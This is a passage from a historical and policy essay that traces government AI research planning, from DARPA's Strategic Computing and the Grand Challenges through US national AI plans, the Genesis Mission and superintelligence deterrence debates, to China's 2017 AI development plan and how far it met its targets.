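A separate expert system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. It assessed threats to the carrier's group of ships and recommended responses. The Navy found it useful on exercises and took an improved version on a six-month tour, although it could not keep up with events in real time. Secrecy slowed its development because the Carnegie Mellon researchers who built it had no security clearances. Each time the Navy returned the system for more work, it first removed the classified knowledge, so the researchers had to improve the system without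 seeing that material.

The Pilot's Associate was more ambitious. It was to combine five expert systems to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, and each paid half of its own costs, hoping for an advantage in the contest to build the next fighter. The project was meant to move from simulators to research aircraft, but the complete assistant remained a simulator project and did not enter service. Parts of the speech technology did fly, and F-16 pilots tested a Texas Instruments system that recognised 200 words.

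The most celebrated aid was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, a logistics planner that DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory rushed into use after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Moving an army overseas means fitting tens of thousands of people, vehicles and loads of cargo onto a limited number of ships and aircraft. DART let planners edit the schedule, check whether the available transport could meet it, and revise it if not. They could produce a plan in hours, where older methods had taken weeks.

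DARPA later said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. The time saved is easy to believe, but the financial claim is much harder to check, because it depends on what the same deployment would have cost without DART, and DARPA was assessing the return on its own spending.

The aids did more for their users than the vehicle did, but augmentation may not be the main reason. Roland and Shiman attribute the difference to the customers. The Navy set the requirements for its headquarters systems, its officers tried out prototypes on live data, and their complaints shaped the next version. The Air Force was also closely involved in the Pilot's Associate, whereas the Army had little to do with the vehicle. But the Pilot's Associate had both a committed customer and a human in charge, and these were not enough for it to succeed.

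Even so, augmentation had a clear advantage, because partial success was still useful. A fleet headquarters can use a system that does one job out of five while its staff carry on with the other four, but a driverless vehicle that follows the road correctly nine times out of ten will soon run off it.

### Breakthroughs by schedule

The programme's scheduled research goals had mixed results. Speech recognition did well, and by 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95% accuracy. This was a year ahead of schedule for a vocabulary of that size, though processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. Roland and Shiman judge that work on language exceeded the plan's milestones. Vision fell furthest short, and DARPA dropped the goal of reconnaissance in a changing environment when it revised the plan in 1987. No one produced the general-purpose expert system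 that developers were supposed to adapt to each application, so they had to build a separate system each time.

Some insiders blamed budget cuts. The administration asked Congress for $142 million for the programme in 1986, but after cuts only $104 million was effectively available. The cuts fell mainly on computer architecture, while the AI budget shrank only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million that year and rose the next. Slower work on parallel computers must have delayed some vision research. But vision gained less from extra computing power than any other AI field in the programme, because researchers lacked algorithms that could interpret camera images.

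Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, thought this was bound to happen. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared pursuing AI with existing methods to rowing to the moon. He thought DARPA should wait for a promising opportunity, as a surfer waits for a wave, whereas the original planners had pursued fixed goals regardless of conditions. He cut funding for expert systems and favoured parallel computing, which became the programme's main achievement. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also concludes that many of the goals were premature.

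Schwartz's criticism is only partly fair to the 1983 plan. DARPA had called its planning "a dynamic process", left room for technologies that nobody had yet chosen, and made later funding depend on progress. It revised the vision goals when they proved unrealistic. The dates of the public demonstrations were harder to move because Congress and the press were watching, and those dates distorted the work. Speech recognition also shows that a schedule can succeed when researchers already have a workable method and mainly need to scale it up. The planners wrongly assumed that vision had reached the same stage.

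Roland and Shiman conclude that an agency funding basic research should aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. FRESH is a partial exception. Its developers combined language software with an expert system early on and got a useful tool, but they had a narrow task and a user nearby.

### The law of 2000 and the desert races

Carnegie Mellon kept working on self-driving vehicles after DARPA cancelled Martin's. Navlab's successor, built on a military Humvee, reached 62 miles an hour (100 km/h) on a highway. It used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely discounted. From 1992 DARPA ran a new programme for autonomous ground vehicles, this time with the Army's full support.

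In a defence act passed in October 2000, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making one third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The goal covered "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted. Meeting it required far less machine intelligence than the 1983 plan, though many more vehicles.

To speed up development, DARPA held its first Grand Challenge in March 2004, offering $1 million to the team with the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile (229 km) course through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went farthest, covering 7.4 miles (12 km) before it got stuck. The team was led by William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the original Navlab van.

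DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles (212 km). This time five vehicles finished. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours, an average of about 31 km/h. Its software used laser measurements of the ground just ahead to learn what drivable terrain looked like at that moment, then searched the camera image for similar terrain farther away. This let it adjust to the kinds of changes in light and surface that Martin's vehicle could not handle.

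Stanley covered four times the distance DARPA had wanted in 1983, at about half the top speed. Its task was easier in two respects. DARPA gave the teams a detailed list of positions to follow, so the vehicles did not have to find their own way across the desert, and they did not have to identify targets.

The jump from 12 km to 212 km in 19 months suggests that by then the method was ready and a deadline could help. The 2015 target was still missed. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army programme meant to supply many of the unmanned vehicles. By 2015 the Army had bought thousands of small remote-controlled robots, mostly for dealing with bombs, but had no unmanned combat vehicles in its regular fleet.

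## United States plans from 2016 to 2026

The US government published its first national plan for AI research in October 2016, more than two decades after Strategic Computing ended. The White House released it alongside *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a wider survey of the field by the National Science and Technology Council. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and in the survey it advised them not to take general AI very seriously.

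### The judgement of 2016

The council defined general AI as a future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called such machines "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before late 2036. The council added that private-sector experts agreed general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible measures were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified.

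The council's own evidence showed little consensus. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Those researchers could hardly have thought it very unlikely by 2036. In a footnote, the council gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away.

The council had reasons to distrust optimists. One review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years away. Another found that technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, which is also a reason to doubt the council's own 20-year forecast.

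Hibbard (2016) objected within weeks in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and he suspected that the officials had knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

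The council also asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting close, and this part of its work has aged better. The researchers suggested three kinds of milestone:

- One system copes with a wide range of loosely structured tasks. The example was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- One method does work that used to require several different methods.
- Researchers solve a specific problem such as transfer learning, in which training for one task carries over to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

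Large language models have since passed the milestones for unified methods and transfer learning. The same basic training method now produces systems that translate, write software and describe pictures, and one model can handle all the languages in the council's example. Household robots have progressed much more slowly. The council had recommended that a subcommittee track such milestones and report regularly to senior officials. Tracking milestones was a sounder basis for policy than a 20-year forecast, because officials could check progress and change their minds.

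### Three research plans and no ranking

The companion plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came from the government's Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme. The plan's seven strategies, which were not listed in order of priority, covered long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and social effects, safety and security, shared data, standards and benchmarks, and the research workforce.

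Under the plan, federal money should go to research that industry was unlikely to fund, either because the benefits were too distant or because no single company could capture them. This rule was sensible but left most of the choices open, and an agency could have justified almost any AI project under one of the plan's seven headings. NITRD left research agendas to the individual agencies, and the details to roadmaps that had not yet been written.

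Later administrations added strategies and removed none:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | 7 | 8, with partnerships between government and business | 9, with international collaboration |
| General AI | A long-term goal, "decades away" in most researchers' view | The same text, with a call for sustained basic research | Foundation models are a development towards it; no date |
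| Examples of work for fully autonomous AI | Exploration under water and in deep space | The same | Automated factories, energy systems, deep space, radioactive places |
| Examples of work for people and AI together | Disaster recovery, medical diagnosis | The same | Disaster recovery, scientific discovery |

The first Trump administration's update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), reprinted most of the 2016 text and put its additions in shaded boxes. Nearly 50 people and organisations had answered a call for comments, and none had asked for a strategy to be dropped. Consultation may partly explain why the plans never ranked their strategies, since each strategy has supporters and few people submit comments opposing other people's research.

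The Biden administration's version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), changed more. Its passage on general-purpose AI no longer mentioned decades. It described foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, and named GPT-4 among systems whose skills "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". It called for research to make these models more trustworthy, with fewer fabrications, less bias, better security and clearer explanations. It did not call for research to make them more general, which companies were already doing.

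All three plans favoured augmentation, though they allowed for autonomy in some places. The 2016 planners expected that most AI systems would work with people "rather than replace humans". Their best evidence was a contest held that year to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The winning software had an error rate of 7.5%, and a pathologist had one of 3.5%. Combining their predictions cut the rate to 0.5%, which shows that the software and the pathologist tended to make different mistakes. A pathologist using the software may not do as well as the combined predictions, because a doctor might accept the software's errors or ignore its good advice.

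By 2023, the examples of work suited to autonomous systems had expanded from places people could hardly go to ordinary factories. The 2023 plan added scientific discovery to the work best done by people and AI together, but it also described favorably "autonomous laboratories" in which AI-controlled robots make and test new materials. This tension became more important in 2025, when AI for science became a presidential priority.

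### The researchers' roadmap of 2019

The federal plans contained few goals that anyone could check. Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, supplied many. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work for two scientific bodies, the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Ninety-one researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine companies took part in three workshops, with support from the National Science Foundation. Each workshop covered one research area:

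- *Integrated intelligence* means combining separate skills, such as language, memory and planning, in one system and adapting it to a particular person or organisation. It also includes building large public stores of knowledge that machines can use, and studying human thought.
- *Meaningful interaction* covers mixed teams of people and machines, communication through speech, images and emotion, and systems whose behaviour users can correct directly.
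- *Self-aware learning* means learning from few examples or from instruction, and knowing how far to trust the result. It also includes learning causes as well as correlations.

One of the roadmap's stories illustrates the purpose of integration. In 2036, an AI adviser warns the head of a small business about unrest in Riau, a region of Indonesia where the company has no suppliers. The adviser has worked out that the government will move security forces to Riau, leaving fewer to guard the Strait of Malacca, so piracy will rise and delay the company's shipments. To reach this conclusion, it needs to combine knowledge of politics, geography and the company's supply chain. The managers, who still run the business, then work with the adviser to arrange other suppliers and routes.

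The researchers set goals for 2040 and milestones at five, ten and fifteen years, or roughly 2025, 2030 and 2035. These five are from integrated intelligence:

| Around | Milestone | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 20% of an AI system's maintenance and extension happens through use, without an engineer redesigning it | Cannot be judged, since nobody measures the share |
| 2025 | Memory works across tasks and kinds of knowledge, and keeps track of uncertainty | Partly reached |
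| 2030 | AI reads and analyses scientific papers, using causal models at the level of high school science | Reached early, by a different method |
| 2035 | AI understands long sequences of events with many actors, such as a film | Largely reached, though the evidence is limited |
| 2035 | AI handles new and unexpected situations gracefully | Reached in some settings |

It is hard to judge whether current systems meet the 20% maintenance goal because the roadmap did not define what counts as an extension. Users can now change how an assistant behaves by telling it what they want, and agents can write and repair software, but a model's basic abilities still improve mainly when its developer trains a new version.

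Memory has progressed less than early successes in other areas would suggest. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers often work around this successfully by having models write notes and look them up later. But GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its notes, which shows how much notes can leave out.

Frontier models routinely read scientific papers, and mathematicians now use them to prove new theorems, which goes well beyond high school science. The models still have weaknesses in judgement. Hong reports that in Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

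In 2024, 11 years ahead of the milestone for films, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model finding the moment in a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film when someone takes a piece of paper from a pocket. However, finding a detail is easier than explaining why a character acted as he did, so the demonstration alone does not prove that the model understood the story.

Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to the last milestone. However, the roadmap refers to "complex environments", and mistakes matter much less in a small game than in a hospital or on a road.

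AI advanced faster than leading researchers in the field expected. Gil and Selman wrote in 2019 that AI would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" after 20 years. Their milestones also assumed more hand-built structure than the successful systems needed. The researchers wanted public knowledge stores to grow past a billion facts in a form that machines could reason over, loosely similar to the facts and rules in ICOT's logic programs. Large language models instead learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text. The researchers had partly allowed for this possibility by listing a single uniform system among the designs worth comparing.

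They also asked for research centres with about 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students each, funded for ten years. The National Science Foundation began setting up AI research institutes in 2020, typically with about $20 million each over five years. That is about $4 million a year, far too little to support the 800 people proposed for each centre.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

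In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report. The commission wanted Congress to give the government the authority and money for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest procurement rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

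The commission described AGI as at least equal to human ability in all cognitive domains, and said it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half is a common definition of general AI, and the second describes superintelligence. A programme manager would need to know which of the two to pursue. The recommendation was closer to a call for a roadmap than to a roadmap itself, because it had no budget, date or list of research directions.

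The best-known case against it came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who later led the work on the ten-domain definition of AGI, with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argued that such a project would provoke the attack it was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument runs as follows:

1. A race to superintelligence needs enormous data centres, which a country cannot hide.
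2. A rival that sees the project coming must expect one of two results. Either the project succeeds and its owner can dominate everyone else, or its owner loses control of the system and everyone is in danger.
3. Both results threaten the rival's survival, so it will not simply wait. It can spy on the project, sabotage it through cyberattacks or, in the last resort, bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this threat already deterred any state from seeking superintelligence alone, and they wanted governments to make the deterrence more stable. They called this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also proposed tighter controls on advanced chips and more chip production in the United States.

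The argument depends on how much rivals can see of each other's progress and how much damage they can do. Satellites can spot a data centre under construction but not a better training method, so a country might misjudge how close its rival is. Sabotage may also delay a rival by only a few months if the rival has other data centres and copies of its work. If so, deterrence is weaker than the strategy requires, and the commission's supporters can reply that China will race whatever Washington does. But a race could still be dangerous, because a government that cannot tell how far its opponent has got may strike too early.

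Jack Schwartz's objection to Strategic Computing, that a crash programme cannot produce a missing idea, is weaker here. By 2024 companies had a method that kept improving as they spent more on it, much as speech recognition had in the 1980s. Companies were already funding this work on a vast scale, and the commission argued that a government project would mainly add speed and priority over other buyers.

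### The Action Plan and the missing research plan

The second Trump administration did not adopt the proposal as a programme to build AGI. It published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) summarised the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan is based on the idea that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so its main goal is for the United States to rank first.

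According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), two of the administration's research priorities were theoretical and experimental work to advance AI capabilities, and fundamental progress in interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. The first is close to what companies already do for profit, so the administration had partly departed from the 2016 rule of funding what industry would not.

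The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations and found that a majority had made progress by 27 August 2026, even counting only what the public could verify. That is a good record for a government plan, but the count measures administrative progress and gives a recommendation to publish a document the same weight as one to solve a research problem.

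The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promised a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan to replace the one from 2023, but more than a year later no replacement had been published. In August 2026, The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) referred to an AI plan that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) "still owes", and the office's releases from late May to late October include no such plan.

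Shorter documents partly filled the gap. In September 2025 the White House listed AI and quantum computing first among the research priorities for agencies' 2027 budgets, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, named 15 critical technology areas. One was AI and autonomy, which it divided into 12 subfields. These did not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The documents set priorities among fields of science but offer much less guidance on priorities within AI research.

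### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Genesis is meant to use AI to speed up science, not to reach AGI, so it resembles the commission's proposal only in that comparison. The mission's stated aim was to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. It is run by the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. South Korea later answered with its own mission, K-Moonshot.

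The doubling target has a deadline, but it will be hard to check whether it has been met because economists have no agreed measure of research productivity. Counting papers or patents would be especially misleading, because AI makes both easier to write.

The order required the department to build an American Science and Security Platform, mostly from computers, scientific data, AI models and laboratories it already had. In a typical use, a scientist looking for a better battery material would specify the properties it should have. A model trained on chemical data would propose candidates, and an AI agent would choose the most promising ones and run simulations. A robotic laboratory would then make and measure the best candidates, and the model would use the results to propose the next batch, in a cycle that could run day and night.

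Deadlines in the order count from the day of signing:

| Due in 2026 | Task | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January (day 60) | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges | The department published 26 on 12 February |
| 22 February (day 90) | Identify the available federal computing resources | An internal inventory, with no duty to publish |
| 24 March (day 120) | Choose the first data sets and models, and plan how to add more | An internal plan, with no duty to publish |
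| 22 July (day 240) | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments run by robots and directed by AI | The White House announced over $5 billion for the mission that day |
| 21 August (day 270) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | No demonstration in the headlines of OSTP's releases |

The list of challenges was longer than the order required. It came out about three weeks after the deadline, but the department only had to send it to the White House by then and may have done so on time. The announcement of 22 July was about money and does not show that the department had finished its review of robotic laboratories.

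The demonstration in August was the first real test of whether the platform worked. OSTP's list of releases is weak evidence that the department missed it, because the department makes its own announcements. The order only required the department to "seek to" demonstrate an initial capability on one problem, so a modest result would have satisfied it. Strategic Computing's 1985 road test was much easier to fail because it required specific distances and speeds.

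Most of the other deadlines were for lists, inventories and reviews. These are useful preparation, but meeting them all would not show that scientists had made discoveries sooner.

The Genesis order provides for both "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation". People choose the challenges and decide what would count as a solution, while agents can explore designs, run experiments and evaluate the outcomes. Licklider had reserved judging results for people, but Genesis gives some of that judging to agents, at least within a cycle of experiments. It therefore goes further towards autonomy than the 2023 plan, which described discovery as joint work.

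How far automation goes will vary by field. In materials science, a robot can measure whether a sample conducts electricity, and the experimental cycle can run unattended for days. In fusion research, each experiment may need a huge shared machine with human operators, so AI mostly helps scientists choose what to try. According to the Action Plan, as quoted by AIP, better predictions are of little use if scientists cannot "increase the scale of experimentation" to test them, which is a practical reason to automate laboratory work as well as the thinking.

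### Public and private money

Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council. That was roughly what DARPA had spent on all of Strategic Computing, before adjusting for inflation. The $5 billion for Genesis is much larger, but it covers science as well as AI, and the headline gives no time period.

Companies spend far more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and model training, as much as the total announced for Genesis. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, or 25 times the Genesis total. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Stargate was a statement of intent and its data centres will also serve paying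 customers.

In 2016 the council foresaw that the private sector would be "the main engine of progress on AI", but worried that companies would underinvest in basic research because they could not earn the money back soon enough. The largest technology companies have since become more eager to fund general AI than anything else, although it had seemed a clear case of this problem, being a distant goal with no product in sight. Federal planners can still influence the direction of that work through contracts, chips, electricity and rules, but their research budgets are too small to set it. Even Genesis depends on the companies. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models had cost the government little or nothing to develop.

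### Super intelligence as a White House priority

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October *Lawfare*, a journal on national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The most likely effect on research is more demand for evaluation, because testers who have only a month with a new model need quick and reliable ways to find out what it can do. The older plans had treated evaluation as one strategy among many.

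On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. The choice of an intelligence chief over a science official suggests that the task force will deal with security before research. The terminology had also changed by then, and the White House website listed "Lead the World in SI" (super intelligence) as its first priority. Ten years earlier, the White House had advised agencies that superintelligence should have little effect on their policies.

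The slogan sets another target based on rank, with no date or list of research directions. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is responsible for finding those directions.

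## China's 2017 plan and its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which American officials have since often cited as a reason to move faster. The council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That target depends on how China ranks against other countries, but the council also set intermediate dates, gave figures for the industry's size and listed research directions, so there is more to check than in most such plans.

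The motives were largely domestic. Growth was slowing, the population was ageing, and the council hoped that AI would raise productivity and improve public services. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in theory, algorithms and high-end chips. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, called the plan "not a moonshot" because it was more like a wish list than a single clear goal, with little about how to achieve what it listed.

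### Three stages

The full text is available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of a project that translates Chinese technology policy. It divides the work into three stages:

| By | Theory and technology | Core AI industry | With related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
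| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess security |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and norms |

The plan's only numerical targets are for industry. The State Council did not define a "major breakthrough". It also did not distinguish core industries from related ones, which later made even the numerical targets hard to check. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that the drafters themselves might call their targets "educated guesses".

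### The research directions

The council expected five directions to serve practical uses fairly soon.

*Big-data intelligence* means turning large amounts of data into knowledge, and knowledge into decisions. The plan called for researchers to combine learning from data with stored facts, and to find ways to make good decisions when some information is missing. A railway might use such a system to read years of repair logs, work out which parts tend to fail together and decide when to take a train out of service. The plan also called for "knowledge maps", networks of linked facts with billions of entries.

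*Cross-media reasoning* relates text, pictures, sound and video to one another by converting them to a common form. A computer could then compare a witness's spoken description of a van with footage from street cameras. The council wanted machines that sense better than humans do and sensing systems that cover whole cities, and it named policing as a use.

The plan uses the term *swarm intelligence* mostly for people solving problems together over the internet, rather than for drones. The council wanted methods for organising and rewarding tens of millions of people doing this, as the volunteers who write Wikipedia do on a smaller scale.

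*Hybrid augmented intelligence* keeps a person in the loop. The research included "human-machine smart symbiosis", a phrase close to Licklider's "man-computer symbiosis" of 1960, as well as links between brains and computers, and machines that reason about causes and make intuitive judgements. The council wanted the combination of person and machine to learn and reflect at a level that would "approach or exceed human intelligence". It also asked for trial systems, including a driving system shared by a person and a computer and platforms for nuclear power station safety and for judging industrial risks, each with a person still responsible.

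*Autonomous unmanned systems* act without a human operator. The State Council asked for machines that could understand complicated surroundings, locate themselves accurately, navigate and coordinate with one another. It listed cars, ships, trains and drones; robots for homes, space, the sea and the polar regions; and workshops with no staff. Researchers would get shared operating systems and test sites, so that each team need not build its own.

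The plan set no level of performance for either of the last two, so a Chinese ministry could report progress on unmanned systems after almost any improvement. DARPA, by contrast, specified in 1983 how far and how fast its vehicle should drive.

The council planned for both autonomous AI and AI that augments people. It expected AI to take over repetitive and dangerous tasks, while cooperation between people and machines became the main way of producing goods and services. It also funded long-term research in three areas that might change the whole field: advanced machine learning, computing modelled on the brain, and quantum computing.

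### The figures for 2020

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan with much more specific targets. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) includes them.

For speech recognition, the ministry wanted an average accuracy of 96% for Chinese across several settings. The Chinese companies iFlytek, Baidu and Sogou had each advertised 97% in November 2016, a year before the ministry set the target, but those were their own figures, presumably for clear recordings. WenetSpeech, a 2021 paper that introduced a collection of 10,000 hours of varied Mandarin, reported tests of openly available systems on it. The best got about 9% of characters wrong on internet audio and about 16% on meetings. Commercial systems may have done better, but 96% in every setting was probably still out of reach in 2020.

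The target for faces was to recognize over 90% correctly in "complex dynamic scenes". The American standards agency NIST tested face recognition in 2018 on photographs of about 12 million people, and the best programs failed in about 0.2% of searches. Yitu, a Shanghai company, was among the leaders. But most of the photographs were mugshots, which are much easier to recognize than faces in a moving crowd, and the ministry did not specify a test for crowds.

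The ministry's target for translation between Chinese and English was over 85% accuracy, though there is no standard way to measure translation accuracy as a percentage. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers, many of them in Beijing, reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Raters gave both about 69 points out of 100, so the professionals would also have missed the target on that scale.

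The chip target is the easiest to check. The ministry wanted a chip for data centres that performed 128 trillion calculations a second, at more than 1 trillion per watt. The best chip from the American company NVIDIA was about that fast in 2017. Huawei's Ascend 910 reached 256 trillion in 2019, double the target, but it used up to 310 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt, which narrowly missed the efficiency target. However, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the chip, until American export rules ended that arrangement in 2020.

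Most of these targets were safe because they were close to what companies could already do. The ministry was less careful with its target for medical imaging. It wanted systems that would detect over 95% of common diseases and miss under 1%, but these figures make little sense together unless the first measures something other than the share of cases found.

### Provinces, cities and companies

A Chinese technology plan contains few direct orders and usually has no budget. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan describes a "call-and-response" in which the leadership announces that a technology matters, local officials who want promotion take visible steps to support it, and companies and investors pursue the subsidies. After the 2017 plan, a branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people across security cameras, and a development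 zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund.

The Ministry of Science and Technology ran an office with 15 other agencies to carry out the plan. It also named four companies to a "national team": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that all four companies were already doing this work.

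Eleven provinces set 2020 targets for the core AI industry that added up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national goal of 150 billion, according to Zeng (2020) in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. The targets of Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national goal. Estimates of the industry's actual size in 2020 ranged from 40 to 160 billion yuan, and most were well below the goal. Some companies relabelled ordinary products as AI to collect subsidies. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that put the share of fake AI companies at "90% or even 99%", a figure that must depend on a very strict definition of AI.

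### Did the plan cause the progress?

Zeng argues that the State Council followed the lead of companies and provinces. Fourteen provinces had issued 20 AI plans before 2017, and many later ones were relabelled old plans. Triolo and Goodrich report that investment deals were increasing in early 2017, months before the plan came out, and that Chinese companies received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI that year.

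The order of events is less clear than Zeng suggests. One of Zeng's examples of local initiative, a Guangdong plan for intelligent manufacturing announced in February 2016, came before the national AI plan but after Made in China 2025, a national policy of May 2015 that promoted smart manufacturing. The central government also issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016.

Sheehan, who watched the response first-hand and talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students, believes the plan had a real effect. He saw a surge of start-ups and a large expansion of university research. The state's influence is probably easiest to see in universities. The council had asked for degrees in AI, and the education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate programmes in 2019 and several hundred more over the next four years. Their first students graduated only in 2023, so these programmes cannot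 have trained the people who led China's best laboratories.

Investment in Chinese AI did not rise steadily after the plan. By Zeng's figures, financing for Chinese AI companies fell by about a third in 2019, two years after the plan. By Sheehan's, which come from another source, it peaked at about $25 billion in 2021 and fell to $8.6 billion in 2024, although Chinese models improved enormously over that period. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) places the plan in a "Go-Go Era" of generous funding and minimal regulation that lasted only until early 2020. The plan did not start the boom, and it could not keep private money flowing. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the plan enlarged an existing boom and spread it to cities that would otherwise have had little part in it.

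By 2026 the state had found more precise ways to influence companies. Charles Sun of Yale describes several in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. The finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that used Chinese chips. Such subsidies can lead companies to choose Chinese chips without an official order.

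### The 2025 checkpoint

China's AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and included over 6,200 companies, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. The article refers only to the "AI industry", without specifying whether that includes related industries. If it does, China reached less than a quarter of the 5 trillion yuan it had planned for 2025. If the figure covers only the core industry, China reached three times its 2025 goal and passed its 2030 goal five years early.

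To assess China's AI technology, Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) uses a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In March 2026, seven of the 28 most capable language models in the ranking came from Chinese developers, more than from any country except the United States.

| Goal for 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Some technologies and applications lead the world | Reached, since "some" is easy to satisfy. China had many of the best open-weight models |
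| Major breakthroughs in basic theory | Disputed |
| Core industry over 400 billion yuan | Probably reached, with doubts about what the total includes |
| AI is the main force behind industrial upgrading | Not shown. Even 1.2 trillion yuan is under 1% of an economy of about 140 trillion |
| First AI laws, norms and security assessments | Reached. Binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, but there is no general AI law |

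Whether China met the plan's goal for theory depends on what counts as theory. The Chinese company DeepSeek found cheaper ways to train large models, and in January 2025 its R1 model showed that a model could learn much of its reasoning by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Other laboratories quickly adopted such methods. But the basic design of language models came from Google, and OpenAI had already released a reasoning model in September 2024. A theorist might therefore consider DeepSeek's work an excellent improvement on other people's ideas, though an engineer could reasonably call it a major breakthrough.

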